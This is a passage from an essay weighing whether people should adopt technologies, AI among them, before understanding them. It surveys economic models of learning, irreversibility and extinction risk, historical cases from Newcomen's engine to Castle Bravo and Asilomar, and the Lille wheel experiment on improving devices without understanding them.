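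Many economists use a function with constant relative risk aversion γ, in which the value of an extra unit of consumption, v′, equals c to the power −γ. Then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so P exceeds 2A only if γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining one well-known puzzle about share prices would require a value of about 30. So for many plausible preferences, the prospect of better research is a reason to consume more of the product now.

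Irreversibility makes caution more attractive. Gollier and colleagues model it by assuming that people can't remove the substance faster than it decays. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, the best research they consider reduces first-period consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 when the build-up is irreversible. With γ = 2, irreversibility and the wealth effect have opposite effects on consumption, so better research can raise or lower it.

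The farmers' decision is simpler because they are risk-neutral and nothing they do later can bring back the bees. In the model of Gollier and colleagues, by contrast, someone who consumed too much early can usually compensate by consuming less later. The model also addresses a narrower question than whether people should use a technology. A product that looks dangerous enough on present evidence deserves caution whatever the value of γ.

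### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger, which a "disaster" would reveal at some unknown date. Every sector using the new technology would then suffer damage in proportion to how advanced that technology had become, and some of those sectors could not switch back.

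Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the danger exists. If μ is the probability that it exists and λ is the yearly rate at which an existing danger would cause a disaster, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) until a disaster occurs. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial μ of 20 per cent and a λ of 0.05, so that an existing danger takes an average of 20 years to cause a disaster. The probability then falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

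A government that wants the best result for society should let the least dangerous sectors adopt first and add others as its confidence grows. Adoption typically starts slowly and then accelerates. In the numerical example, a disaster costs a sector one to five times its output, and half the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

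Surprisingly, a better technology should therefore be adopted later. This is partly because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Also, when output grows quickly, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. Both reasons hold only when the damages are large. If a disaster would cost a sector less than the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

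Even this cautious policy does not require full understanding. In the example, the last sectors adopt while the probability of a hidden danger is still between 1 and 3 per cent, and nobody ever learns how the technology works.

Private firms would adopt the technology faster than the government wants, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since a use that is disastrous for society can be profitable for the company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this outcome by temporarily barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology and letting the others choose freely. The government needs to know roughly which sectors those are.

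### Gans's objection

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology's harms at the same speed whether everybody uses it or nobody does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that people can't recognise many of AI's harms until it is widely used. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he studies the same question but changes their assumption about learning.

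His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone discovers this in the first period equals the scale of use, so use at half the full scale reveals the harm half the time, and full use always reveals it.

Suppose full use of AI is worth 10 per period, the harm, if real, subtracts 30 per period, and a government puts the probability of harm at 35 per cent. One period of full use is worth 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5, so a government that could learn nothing would refuse. But if the government learns the truth after one period of use and can reverse its decision, it should adopt AI fully at once. It loses 0.5 on average in the first period and continues only if AI is safe, which adds 0.65 × 10 = 6.5, for an expected total of 6.

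If nobody can reverse adoption, full use is worth −0.5 in each period, or −1 in total. Even so, the government should not refuse altogether. Half-scale use is worth −0.25 on average in the first period. In the second, the government gains an average of 6.5 from the chance that AI is safe. It loses 1.75 from harm that it has discovered but can't undo, and 3.5 from harm that it missed and has now expanded. The total over both periods is 1, compared with 0 for refusing.

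Gans compares each case with one in which people learn nothing. Below, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using AI | Adopt more at first | Optimists adopt less, pessimists may adopt more |
| Without using AI | No change | Optimists adopt less, pessimists do not change |

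Both papers can therefore be right about the world each describes. Delay reduces output in both models, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's it also produces knowledge, as it does for farmers who are waiting for a study. Waiting produces no knowledge in Gans's model, which matches the case of farmers who can learn the truth only by using the technology.

Most real cases lie in between, and the pesticide example shows when waiting is better. Suppose the outside study has a probability s of detecting a harmful pesticide, and the farmers go ahead if it finds nothing. Waiting is then worth 9 − 15 × (1 − s), because they lose the bees whenever the study misses the danger. This exceeds the 3 they would get from immediate use only if s is above 0.6. Pausing can therefore be worse than not pausing if researchers are unlikely to find the danger.

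The kind of learning that is possible depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess outside the market. Gans accepts that people can test drugs and building materials in advance, because these behave much the same in a laboratory as outside it. A new social media algorithm, however, may seem harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once millions use it.

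Gans's conclusion depends on the harms he has in mind. He points out that much of the concern is about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he considers similar to the harms people feared from earlier information technology. His model assumes that damage is proportional to use and that a period of full use always reveals it. The case for fast adoption is much weaker if the harm spreads like the fungus or stays hidden for years. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a Project Syndicate article for general readers, Gans himself expects some of AI's consequences to be hard to reverse, and he favours small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

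He also wants governments to support several different AI designs, so that people can switch if the dominant one proves harmful. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep technologies easy to change.

### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a newer model in which a company learns about its technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass, and expansion is irreversible. The company may know more than the regulator. It may also suffer less than society if the technology is harmful, or gain disproportionately if it is good.

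Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. She sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself with her current information. A company with worrying private information can still go more slowly, and they prove that when it does, society is at least as well off as at the cap. This is because the company has less reason than society to hold back, so if slowing down is worthwhile for the company, it is also worthwhile for society.

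They show that no policy gives the regulator a better guarantee than the speed limit when she doesn't know what the company knows and wants. If the technology can expand only in a finite number of steps, the speed limit is also the only policy that offers this guarantee and that she would never have reason to abandon later.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same authors, raised a problem with relying on developers' reports. Developers are best placed to learn about a technology's dangers, but they often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. A speed limit addresses this problem because it doesn't depend on those reports.

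The guarantee protects the regulator from a company whose knowledge and motives she can't see, but it doesn't rule out the technology doing more damage than she thought possible. To calculate the cap, she needs probabilities and estimates of harm. She also needs a way to measure how far the company has expanded.

Waiting can reveal a danger, and it also gives people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a dangerous technology may become safe over time, though less readily at a large scale. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, with a cap that takes this into account.

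### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) leaves out learning and asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth if people knew the size of the risk.

In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each year of use. People should keep using it until the value of a year of life, divided by yearly consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10. The value of a year of life is now about 6 times yearly consumption for the average American, because economists put the former at around $250,000 and the latter is around $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, since extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive.

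How quickly the ratio rises depends on γ, the same measure of risk aversion as before. If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, so people would use AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57 per cent and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should stop when the ratio reaches 5. The ratio for Americans is already higher than that, so they should not start using AI with either value of γ.

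(A high γ supports caution here, although it weakened the case for caution in the model of Gollier and colleagues. There it made people less worried about a future in which they would know more. Here it makes additional wealth a poor reward for risking everyone's life.)

Jones also considers a one-time gamble on introducing AI. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of at most 4.9 per cent in return for growth of 10 per cent a year. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1 per cent, because well-being has a ceiling in this model. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to about 29 per cent, even with growth of 10 per cent. This is the strongest economic argument in these papers for accepting a grave danger, because it weighs possible deaths against longer lives.

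Jones acknowledges that he leaves out work on safety, and that delay may be best until people have reduced the risk as far as they can. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, while many people think extinction is worse. Tom Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends the paper and calculates how long a pause should last. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code. In his corrected version, some pause is optimal for certain values.

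### The numbers behind the answers

Jones describes his yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent as "completely made up", yet the choice between them decides whether people in his model use AI for decades or not at all. Acemoglu and Lensman get their 20 per cent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts, who were asked only about existential risk. They say there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values their model needs.

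The models can therefore show which facts matter and how they combine, but people have to learn the facts about AI another way. The facts important to the decision to wait are whether researchers can find a harm before wide use, whether people can stop in time, and whether a small trial does only small damage.

People may be able to decide without knowing every number precisely. When the loss is 150 and a study is coming, the farmers should wait if the probability of harm is above 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent. When the loss is 20 and they can stop, they should wait only if the probability is above 1 in 3, or about 33 per cent. A farmer who thinks the probability is somewhere between 2 and 30 per cent can't decide in the first case, but she can start spraying in the second.

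## What the history of technology shows

Defenders of the argument from human progress judge the risks of a new technology by history, in which people have often used technologies they didn't understand and been better off for it. Several famous technologies fit this pattern, although the people who introduced them usually knew more than the argument suggests.

### Four technologies that worked before anyone could explain them

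In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, built a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley, England. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and outside air pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Physicists had known since the previous century that air has weight, but nobody had a theory of how heat produces work. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first one in 1824. He showed that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures it runs between.

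Newcomen therefore had a partial mechanistic understanding. He also had a worst-case bound, though he may not have thought of it that way, because his boiler held steam at barely more than atmospheric pressure. A split seam could scald the men beside it but could not blow up the engine house.

Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, knew much less about why his method worked. In 1796 he scratched matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into a boy's arm, and later found that the boy did not catch smallpox when exposed to it. Nobody described antibodies until 1890. But doctors already had decades of experience with a riskier practice, deliberately infecting people with a small dose of smallpox. During a 1721 epidemic in Boston, about 2 per cent of people infected this way died, compared with about 14 per cent of those who caught smallpox naturally. Jenner was improving on a method with a track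 record, and smallpox killed many of those who did nothing.

Ether had only a short record as an anaesthetic when the dentist William Morton used its vapour to put a patient to sleep at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston on 16 October 1846, while a surgeon operated on a growth in the man's neck. Morton had tried ether on his own patients for a few weeks, and people had inhaled it for fun at parties for decades. Researchers have since identified several proteins that anaesthetics act on, but they still can't fully explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. An overdose of ether could kill, but the effect wore off in fresh air, so a doctor who noticed trouble could often take the inhaler away in time. Chloroform, which many British doctors preferred from 1847, sometimes stopped the heart before anyone could react.

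The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, after doctors had used closely related drugs for more than twenty years. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation. Most side effects stopped when the patient stopped taking the pills, but doctors did not connect aspirin with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, until about 1980. Vane's explanation of how aspirin relieves pain had not revealed this danger.

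| Technology | Mechanistic understanding | Track record at the start | Worst-case bound | Could people notice and correct a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine | Partial | None | Yes, because of the low pressure | Yes |
| Smallpox vaccination | None | Indirect, from the older practice | None | They could stop vaccinating, but not undo an infection |
| Ether | Almost none | A few weeks in patients, decades at parties | None | Often |
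| Aspirin | None | Long, for related drugs | None | Usually, but one rare harm took about 80 years to find |

All four are good counterexamples to the full-understanding standard. The table leaves out that in every case, a single engine, injection or dose could harm only a few people, like a pesticide that stays in the field where it is sprayed. The total damage therefore grew with the number of uses, and doctors and engineers could learn from the first cases before millions of people were involved.

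### How many medicines lack a known mechanism

Medicine still works this way to some extent. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe points out that regulators require convincing evidence that a new drug is safe and effective, but do not require the company to know its mechanism of action, the biological interaction that produces its effect. Even after thalidomide had injured thousands of unborn children, American lawmakers did not demand an explanation of how drugs work, only better evidence of their safety and effectiveness.

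Knowing how a drug works still helps. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, companies may be able to shorten or skip the second phase of clinical testing if they understand a drug's mechanism well. *Assessing the credibility of a drug's effects*, a study of Dutch medicines regulators, found that the regulators trust a trial result more when they believe in the drug's supposed mechanism, and less when the data conflict with it.

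Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012) found in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* that two figures often cited to show how little medicine understands are much too high. The figures, which they traced to two earlier reviews, are that 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known target (the molecule that a drug binds to in order to produce its effect) and that up to 18 per cent have no well-defined mechanism. In a database of 1,382 approved drugs, they found 127 with no listed target. They set aside 49 that did not suit the analysis, such as ointments and drugs that do not act on a protein. For the other 78, they used software to compare each drug's chemical structure with those of compounds known to bind to any of more than 2,500 targets, and then searched the literature.

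Most of the missing targets were in published papers that the databases had overlooked. After a database update and a further search, only 13 drugs, about 1 per cent, still had no plausible target. In a separate list of drugs approved around the world, the share without a plausible target fell from 25 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Other counts of drugs with no known target or mechanism are higher. *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) lists 1,669 drugs and reports targets for 1,578 approved in the United States, which leaves at most about 5 per cent without one. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) found that the mechanism was unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2023, or about 8 per cent, and for 12 of 424 at the European Medicines Agency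 (EMA), or about 3 per cent. Lau and Seifert suggest that the FDA is more willing to accept drugs that are not fully understood. Researchers have had less time to study new drugs than old ones, which probably explains part of the gap between these figures and the 1 per cent for all approved drugs.

A reasonable estimate is therefore between 1 and 8 per cent, depending on which drugs are included and how "mechanism" is defined. This understates how much is unknown, because knowing a drug's target is not enough to understand how the drug works. Santos and colleagues give the example of antipsychotics, which doctors think work mainly by blocking a dopamine receptor. They also bind strongly to many other receptors, and nobody has shown whether this contributes to their effect. Sometimes the accepted target is wrong. Databases listed a group of receptors as targets of the anti-nausea drug benzquinamide,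 but when Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested it, they found no substantial effect on any of them.

Drug regulators accept a good track record in place of a complete explanation, but companies have to build that record in trials before a drug goes on sale.

### Why poorly understood techniques stop improving

In *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) describes more precisely what people lose when they don't know why something works. He compares a technique to a recipe, a set of instructions for producing something. Every technique has what he calls an epistemic base, the knowledge of nature that supports it. The narrowest base contains only the fact that the technique works. People found such techniques by accident or by trial and error, and could still use them successfully.

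The beliefs behind a technique don't have to be true. Mokyr mentions people who drained swamps because they believed that bad air caused malaria. They were wrong, but they got rid of the mosquitoes' breeding grounds. Other techniques need a wide base of knowledge before anyone can invent them. It is hard to imagine somebody discovering magnetic resonance imaging by accident.

A technique with a narrow epistemic base tends to stop improving. An inventor who knows why something works can adjust it more easily and avoid projects that cannot succeed. Alchemists, including Isaac Newton, spent years trying to make gold because they did not know enough chemistry to see that their methods could not work. Mokyr compares the epistemic base to a fixed input in production, such as a farmer's land. If the base does not grow, each further effort improves the technique less, and progress may stop.

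Mokyr uses this to explain why growth was so slow before about 1750. Europeans had many good inventions, but they practised "iron-making without metallurgy" and farming without soil science. Output grew by about 0.15 to 0.20 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent or more later. An economy doubles in roughly 350 to 460 years at the slower rates and in 47 years at 1.5 per cent. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, an article about the award he shared that year, likewise reports that major inventions between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries did not lead to the steady refinements people now expect. Growth has other causes too, and Mokyr says that knowledge has little effect without institutions that let people put it to use.

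Vaccination fits his account well. Almost ninety years passed between Jenner's vaccine and the next one for people, which Louis Pasteur introduced against rabies in 1885. By then Pasteur and others had shown that microbes cause disease, so researchers knew to look for the microbe behind a disease and could try to weaken it in a laboratory.

The steam engine is a less clear-cut example. In the 1770s the engineer John Smeaton varied the parts of a small Newcomen engine one at a time, measured the results, and used them to build engines about twice as efficient as earlier ones. James Watt then saved far more fuel by condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Both men worked decades before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, so engineers can greatly improve a technology with careful measurement and only a partial theory.

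Carnot wrote about engines that already existed. Mokyr notes that in the last two centuries the knowledge behind an invention has often widened after the invention appeared, and sometimes because of it. If a government had banned Newcomen's engine until somebody explained it, the explanation might have come much later. This supports the argument from human progress more strongly than the engine's usefulness alone, because it means that requiring people to understand a technology before they use it can delay that understanding.

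Even a well-understood technology needs a track record. Once Vane had explained how aspirin works, chemists could design painkillers that were gentler on the stomach. The American company Merck introduced one of them, rofecoxib, in 1999 under the name Vioxx. It withdrew the drug in 2004, after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

### Boilers, radium and a hydrogen bomb

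The damage a Newcomen engine could do was limited because it used low-pressure steam. From about 1800, Richard Trevithick in Cornwall and Oliver Evans in Philadelphia built engines that used steam at several times atmospheric pressure. These were small and powerful enough to drive boats and locomotives, but their boilers could burst violently. One of Trevithick's exploded at Greenwich in 1803 and killed at least three men. Engineers had nearly a century of experience with steam by then, but mostly with engines that could not fail in this way.

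In the United States, where high-pressure engines were common on river steamboats, the Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions between 1816 and 1848, with more than 2,500 deaths. People disagreed about the cause. One popular theory was that overheated metal split the water into an explosive gas. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its members burst boilers on purpose, found that ordinary steam pressure was enough to explain the accidents, and measured how much iron weakens as it gets hotter.

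Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838 that required inspections but gave inspectors little guidance on what to check. A stricter law in 1852 limited the working pressure of boilers, required inspectors to test each boiler with water at one and a half times that pressure, and made engineers obtain a licence. Explosions became less frequent but did not stop. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,100 people died.

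Carnot's theory would not have prevented these deaths, because it concerns how much work an engine can do, not when a boiler bursts. The passengers' safety depended on knowing how strong the iron was and how high the pressure could rise. Engineers could have measured the iron's strength and the pressure decades earlier, without stopping the use of steam and without a theory of heat.

Other rules for steam engines had a weaker basis than the steamboat law, for which Congress could draw on experiments into what was killing people. Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, uses this law to argue against hasty regulation of AI. It says that legislators applied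 their experience of runaway horses to machines that were much less likely to escape their drivers. It also claims that people grew used to slow vehicles and did not learn to get out of the way of fast ones, so more were hurt after Parliament repealed the rule in 1896. AEI cites no evidence for this last claim, although the rule plausibly delayed learning by use.

Early experience with X-rays and radium was misleading because the harm took years to appear. Doctors began using X-rays within months of Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery in 1895. Clarence Dally, an assistant to Thomas Edison, routinely tested X-ray tubes on his hands. He developed burns and then cancer, lost both arms, and died in 1904. His case was fairly clear evidence of the danger, yet many shoe shops still used X-ray machines to check the fit of children's shoes half a century later.

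From 1917 a company in New Jersey employed young women to paint watch dials with luminous radium paint, and taught them to shape the brush with their lips. Radium behaves chemically like calcium, so the body stores some of it in the bones, where it continues to give off radiation. For the first few years the painters seemed healthy. Then their jaws began to decay, and many died. The company's chemists handled radium behind lead screens and with tongs, so some people there knew it was dangerous. After investigators from Harvard blamed the radium in 1924, the company kept their report from being published.

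An observer in 1920 who relied on the track record would have called the work safe. In 1925 a doctor checked whether swallowed radium leaves the body by measuring the radioactivity of the painters' breath. That test was already possible when the company opened, even though nobody could yet have explained how radiation causes cancer. Finding that radium stayed in the body would have been a good reason to stop the women from licking their brushes.

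The Castle Bravo nuclear test went wrong even though its planners knew a great deal about the mechanism. On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners had expected a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

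The device was the first American hydrogen bomb to use a solid fuel, lithium deuteride. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that 40 per cent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, and that the scientists did not realise how much the fuel would add to the yield. They understood most of the reactions in the bomb, but they expected the rest of the lithium, the isotope lithium-7, to contribute very little. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, which fuelled more fusion.

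They also had bad luck with the weather, though they had some warning. *The Bravo Accident* recounts that forecasters downgraded the outlook for Bikini to unfavourable during the night, and that the task force sent its ships 50 miles further out to sea but went ahead with the test. Fallout reached 239 Marshallese on nearby atolls, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Later estimates of the number of islanders are higher. The National Security Archive reports an estimate by the US National Cancer Institute that fallout from American tests might account for up to 1.6 per cent of all cancers among Marshall Islanders alive between 1948 and 1970. For the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae, the figure was 55 per cent.

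### Two dangers that scientists examined first

Physicists on the atomic bomb project had already considered a worse possibility than a high yield. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse, starting a reaction that could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this extremely unlikely, and the group continued to check the problem before the first test in July 1945.

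Teller and two colleagues at Los Alamos, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up the calculation in 1946. A fire spreads only if the burning material heats what is next to it faster than the heat escapes, so they compared the energy that nitrogen fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they had no measurements, they made assumptions that favoured ignition. The losses were still greater than the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die out.

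This was a worst-case bound. The physicists needed only to show that one particular outcome was impossible, or close to it. They could do this without predicting exactly what the bomb would do, and they were unsure whether it would work at all. The planners of Castle Bravo, by contrast, relied on a best estimate of the yield. If they had also calculated the yield assuming that all the lithium reacted, they would have had reason to clear a much larger area.

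The Bravo error is also a reason to be careful about the earlier success. Some of the best physicists in the world overlooked an important nuclear reaction, so a calculation that shows a tiny risk may itself be wrong. If it puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, the possibility of a mistake matters far more than the one in a billion. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller seem to have appreciated this. They recommended further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

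Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying kinds of experiment until they had discussed the risks.

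About 140 people, most of them scientists, met for this purpose in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They could not say how dangerous the altered bacteria were, so they sorted experiments by how much harm seemed possible and matched each group with precautions, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms. For riskier work they wanted strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to postpone a few experiments and let most of the others resume. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

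The participants asked for limits and barriers, and did not wait for a full understanding of genes. It is hard to say whether they prevented anything. If the altered bacteria were never very dangerous, there would have been no disaster without the meeting either. Some researchers lost a year or two of work to the delay, which was a small loss given what they knew in 1974.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, an article about calls in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down, credits the 1975 Asilomar conference with helping to keep research from outpacing understanding of the risks. It adds that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. At the time of the conference, most of the people who could do recombinant DNA experiments worked at universities, and Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded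 a year later. A similar agreement would probably have been harder to reach a few years later.

### What a record of survival proves

Technology has done people more good than harm overall, even counting the explosions and the fallout. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts this but thinks the record is less reassuring than it seems. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one, which he explains by saying "We have just been lucky."

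Bostrom illustrates the luck with nuclear weapons. A government needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make one, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that it would be this hard. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Once the method was known, no government could have kept it secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and a few people would have used it to destroy cities.

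The hypothesis in his title is that the urn contains at least one black ball, unless governments become far better at preventing misuse and cooperating with each other. He considers this an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He probably goes too far in attributing the record entirely to luck, since the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere investigated the risk before they acted. But they could do so only because somebody had thought of the danger.

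The record also has a survivorship bias. A list of technologies that people use today contains few failures because people stopped using the failures. Max More's list of technologies that precaution would have stopped includes chlorinated water and X-rays but not radium tonics, which some people drank for their health in the 1920s. Working out how often untested technologies turn out well would require counting all of them, including the ones that few people remember.

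Extinction causes a more extreme version of this bias because it leaves no historians. If a thousand civilisations each adopted ten technologies, and each technology had a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody in the civilisation, about 350 civilisations would survive (0.9 to the power of 10 is 0.35). Historians in all 350 would find no extinction in their past, just as they would if the technologies had been harmless. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken people's confidence in their own record. The bias matters less for disasters that leave plenty of witnesses, such as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which Bostrom counts as devastation.

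Suppose survivorship bias is not a problem. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the fact that no black ball has been drawn so far to estimate the chance of drawing one in the next century. A simple version of this calculation shows how much a clean record can prove.

If each new technology has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in 300 trials is (1 − *p*) to the power of 300. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.01. If the true rate were above 1 per cent, a record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians say the record rules out such a rate at 95 per cent confidence. It does not rule out a rate of 1 per cent or less. In general, *n* trials without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3 divided by *n*, so lowering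 the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 such trials.

At a rate of one per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 100 technologies is 1 − 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 63 per cent. The true rate could be much lower, or zero. The 300 successes are compatible with both a safe future and a very dangerous one.

The calculation also assumes that the trials were comparable, which is its weakest point. Yeast, aspirin and the steam engine could not have destroyed a civilisation however badly they turned out, so their success is almost no evidence about technologies that could. If only 10 of the 300 had that potential, the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. The trials may not be independent either, because new technologies build on old ones and people often repeat the same mistake.

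Castle Bravo shows how a long record can fail to apply. The hydrogen bomb produced two and a half times its planned yield. The United States had carried out more than 40 earlier nuclear tests without a large hydrogen bomb exceeding its planned yield by anything like that much, but none of those tests had used Castle Bravo's new fuel.

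## Can people improve a device they do not understand? Laboratory experiments

Historians can work out how much coal an old steam engine burned, but they can't test how well its builder understood it. In a laboratory, psychologists and anthropologists can give people an unfamiliar device, let them improve it, and test whether their understanding improves as well.

Most of these researchers want to know how early humans came to make bows, kayaks and other tools that no single person could have designed. One view is that people reasoned about how their tools worked. Another is that each generation kept the small changes that helped, often without knowing why, and dropped the rest. If the second view is right, people can make a lot of progress with little understanding of how their tools work, as the argument from human progress assumes.

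### The Lille wheel

Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested the second view in an experiment published in 2019. They asked university students in Lille, France, to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and a student could set each weight at any of 12 distances from the hub, which allows 20,736 arrangements.

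The wheel's speed depends on two properties. It is easier to spin when its weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start when it is slightly unbalanced, with the top and downhill weights further out than the others. Moving a weight outwards to unbalance the wheel also makes it harder to spin, so the best arrangement is a compromise.

Students worked alone in chains of five. Each had five attempts, so a chain made 25. For each attempt, the student chose an arrangement on a computer, an experimenter set the weights, and the speed appeared on the student's screen. Each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. Students earned more money if their own wheels and the next student's were fast.

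After five attempts, each student took a test of understanding. For each of ten pairs of wheels, the student said which wheel would be faster or that there would be no difference. Five pairs tested the effect of distance from the hub, and five tested the effect of balance.

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports that the average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. The students cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. But the average test score across these 14 chains did not really change, going from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47.

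The students had some understanding of the wheel. They scored above the average of about 3.3 that random guessing would have produced. They also tended to choose either balanced wheels or wheels with more weight at the top and on the downhill side, which was a sensible approach. So the experiment shows that people can improve a device while their understanding of it stays poor, but not that they can do so with no understanding at all.

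### Inheriting a theory

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of what makes the wheel faster and passed it on. The wheels in these chains improved at about the same rate as the others. The students' test scores barely changed either.

One reason is that most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, only 6 received a theory that covered both properties. Another 15 read only about the distance from the hub, 17 read only about balance, and 18 received a theory that explained neither.

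A partial theory also narrowed what people tried. Students who read that the weights should be near the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on questions about distance from the hub, but worse on questions about balance. Students who inherited a theory about balance showed the opposite pattern. They had probably never tried the arrangements needed to learn about the other property, since students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap.

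Understanding part of a mechanism can therefore make people less likely to discover the rest. In this experiment it did no harm overall, because students lost about as much understanding of one property as they gained of the other. With a more complicated device, a theory about one property could distract people from many others.

### The dispute over the test

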